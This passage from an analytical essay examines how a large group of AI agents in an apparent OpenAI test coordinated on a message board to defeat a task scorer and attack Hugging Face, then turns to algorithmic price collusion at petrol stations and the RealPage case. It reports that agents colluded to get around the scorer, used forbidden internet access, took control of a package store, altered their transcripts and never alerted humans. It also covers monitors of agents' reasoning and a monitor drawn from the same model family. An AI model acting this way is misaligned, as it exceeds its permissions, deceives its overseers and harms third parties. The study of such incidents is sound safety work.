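About ten hours after the board began, its founder met a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided the participants into specialised groups.

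The coordinator resembles the second mediator that Moreno and Wooders imagine, which gathers information from a coalition's members and gives them new instructions. But the board was open to every agent that found it, and the coordinator had not committed to a rule. Wijk and colleagues describe agents pressuring reluctant partners but report no penalties for refusing.

The agents developed conventions to avoid getting in each other's way. An agent could ask the others to leave a shared resource alone, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared after the agent responsible for it had stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate. The conventions sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Other agents complained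 that someone had overwritten their work.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Signatures reduce the number of agents needed to replace a mediator, but the theorems assume a trusted directory of keys. On the board, a key proved that several messages came from the same agent, but not which agent that was.

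Wijk and colleagues think the agents did things as a group that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even with much more time. But the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the study period, and it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped.

### Agents that accepted a loss

Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's attempt at its task. In one project, agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. They risked failing their tasks and could not benefit from what the others learned. Recruiters looked for agents that were almost out of budget and urged them to volunteer. One volunteer tried an experiment that appears to have ended its run, and the others warned against repeating it.

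Suppose that passing is worth 1 point to each agent, and that a volunteer has a 10% chance of passing. An experiment would destroy that chance but make 700 other agents 1 percentage point more likely to pass. The volunteer would lose 0.1 points, and the others would gain 7 points between them. An agent that counts only its own points refuses, while one that counts everybody's accepts. (These numbers are invented.)

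A k-resilient scheme doesn't protect against such a coalition, because the volunteer doesn't gain. A coalition-proof scheme doesn't either, because the volunteer would do better to back out. A strongly k-resilient scheme does, because the other members gain.

Some volunteers had little to lose. Agents that had already seen the flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. One had a very large budget left but decided its prospects were probably close to zero, and agreed to end its run early. Even slight concern for the others would be enough to make an agent in that position volunteer. Some agents put their own task first. The agent that had proposed reporting on the scorer dropped its own experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high.

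Most agents shared what they discovered without asking for anything in return. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit exchanges of favours, and they did not notice agents letting others do the work and then using the results, which self-interested agents would also be expected to do.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

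| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might be useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to find information useful for their own tasks, and that information would also help the others. Concern for other agents seems to have mattered more in the experiments that put an agent's own task at risk.

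Training may also explain why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI trains its leading models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it trained the internal model that led the attack to be especially persistent and collaborative. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own communication channels, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit came from practice with the official tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, rose sharply.

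An agent with this habit may treat another agent's request as an instruction, without calculating what it would gain. Changing how the model learns to respond to other agents might then prevent more collusion than changing the rewards. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar explanation from a researcher, but investigating it was outside their remit.

The language used to describe the agents was also disputed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called groups on the board "civilizations", and critics replied that such terms distracted from OpenAI's responsibility for its security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that concern but defends the comparison as a way to help non-experts understand the incident. Words like "volunteer" and "sacrifice" are useful for describing what the agents did, but they don't show that the agents felt loyalty.

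### Which agents to count

The coalition's size relative to the group depends on which agents are counted in the group. The table uses 20,000 for "tens of thousands", the lowest number the phrase could mean.

| Agents counted in n | n | Agents in the attack (k) | Share | Is n > 3k? | Is n > 2k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 | About 700 | At most 3.5% | Yes | Yes |
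| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 700 | 58% | No | No |
| Agents active on the board in the attack phase | 533 | More than 479 | Over 90% | No | No |

The last row includes only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them took part only briefly.

The incident doesn't test the n > 3k bound, because OpenAI was not asking the agents to replace a mediator, but the comparison matters to an operator that might rely on such a group to run a protocol. The relevant n is at most 1,200, because agents that never found the board could not have exchanged shares with the others or helped to correct false ones. A coalition of 700 is then too large for both the basic threshold and the lower one that relies on punishment. If using the board at all counts as deviating, all 1,200 agents deviated, and k equals n.

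The total number of agents launched is more useful for estimating how often this kind of collusion occurs in a large test. But it is a poor measure of how willing the agents were, because an agent that never found the board could not join or refuse. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets were more likely to find it. Almost all of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time joined.

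### The role of a shared model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. An operator that counts each model family as one agent would have counted two colluders.

The 95% figure doesn't show that copies collude more readily than different models. Neither report gives the number of agents launched from each model, so most of the agents may have been copies of the internal model. That model had also received extra training in persistence and collaboration, which could help explain the figure. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents show that a coalition can include a second model, but both models came from the same developer.

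Sharing a model may have helped the agents understand each other's messages. Many messages were so terse that an outsider could hardly understand them, yet other agents often seemed to grasp them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. A comparison with a mixed group would show whether different models understand each other as easily.

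### Warnings and missed chances

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, as its own timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
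| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff investigated and found a link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the last of these alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alert of 27 June. In that case the monitor worked and staff identified the message board, but they did not stop the agents. In the deterrence formula, a high chance of detection does not deter if it has no consequences. OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the board's significance.

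OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it had used them mainly for internal coding work, not for research tests like this one. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and seldom considered hiding from people. But OpenAI tested the system only after the breach and gives no false-alarm rate.

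The agents' belief that something would check their work stopped them from simply submitting the flag, but they looked for ways to deceive the check instead of following the rules. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had made part of the record differ from what they actually did, though all the cases found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts.

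No agent reported the others, though a search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting a person. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to contact anyone. Bounties and immunity for informers would not have helped agents that didn't know where to report.

The agents sometimes restrained one another. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. But many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused to take any part on ethical grounds.

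### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their first sets of transcripts, about 285, covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more, some overlapping with the first sets. To check how complete the final collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find out who had written each one. They succeeded for 99 and estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

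The period covered was a bigger restriction. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of those seven days. The investigation did not cover earlier collusion in training, later break-ins at OpenAI itself, or the company's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

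The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. This model had also taken part in the attack, which raises the problem of a monitor reviewing agents from its own family. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and described its work deceptively. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they are not confident they would have detected any. Simple facts, such as the number of agents and messages, are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

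### Petrol stations that adopt pricing software

Collusion through software does not require language models or messages between agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied whether petrol stations in Germany earned higher margins once they let software set their prices. Such software became widely available there in 2017. A station's margin is the price of the fuel minus what the station pays for it.

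No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour typical of an algorithm. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. This method may misclassify some stations, because a station can change how it sets prices for other reasons.

Comparing adopters with other stations could also be misleading. A station might buy the software because it expects local demand to rise, and its margin would then have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters. A brand's decision makes its stations more likely to adopt, but is less likely to be a response to conditions around any one of them. The method works only if the brand's decision doesn't affect a station's margin in other ways, such as through a new marketing campaign.

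In the December 2020 version by Assad and colleagues, adoption raised margins only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. In a working paper by Assad and colleagues from the same year, that increase was 28%, so a margin of 10 cents per litre would become 12.8 cents. The pump price would rise by a much smaller percentage, because most of it covers fuel and taxes.

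This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps each station predict demand, because a station with no competitors should then benefit too, as should the only adopter in a market with two stations. Weaker competition between the two algorithms fits the results better. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say in a separate article that adoption "may have softened competition".

The study doesn't show how this happened. Each algorithm may have learned that cutting its price leads the other to cut its price too, much as the agents in the Cournot markets could keep a market divided without exchanging messages. Alternatively, both stations may have used the same supplier, whose software linked their prices.

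### When the mediator serves the coalition

A supplier that advises several competitors is well placed to coordinate them. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the concern that shared pricing software could act as a hub for collusion, with the firms that adopt it as the spokes. The firms don't need to communicate with each other, because each deals only with the supplier.

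The best-known allegation of collusion through software concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential information about their rents and leases, and that its recommendations helped them raise rents instead of competing for tenants. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

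If the allegations are true, RealPage acted as a mediator for the landlords. In Chicken, a mediator raises the drivers' combined payoff. If the drivers are landlords and yielding means keeping rents high, tenants pay for that gain. Landlords could trust such a mediator to follow its rule and keep their secrets, but it would still harm tenants.

Advice alone can't keep a cartel's prices high in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the sellers play only once. It can do more if the sellers meet repeatedly and expect a price cut to provoke others. A mediator that sets prices for the sellers, like the one in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work, can also change the remaining sellers' prices when one withdraws. Regulators therefore need to know whether firms can easily reject a recommendation, and how the software responds on behalf of the others if one does.

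In November 2025, the Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and could train its software on confidential data only if the data was at least a year old. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement doesn't establish whether the landlords using the software colluded.

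The proposed terms would let RealPage keep advising competing landlords but limit the data it has about them, and a monitor would check that it complies. The effect of the data limit would depend on how quickly rents change. If last year's rents are a good guide to this year's, the software could still make similar recommendations to competing landlords.
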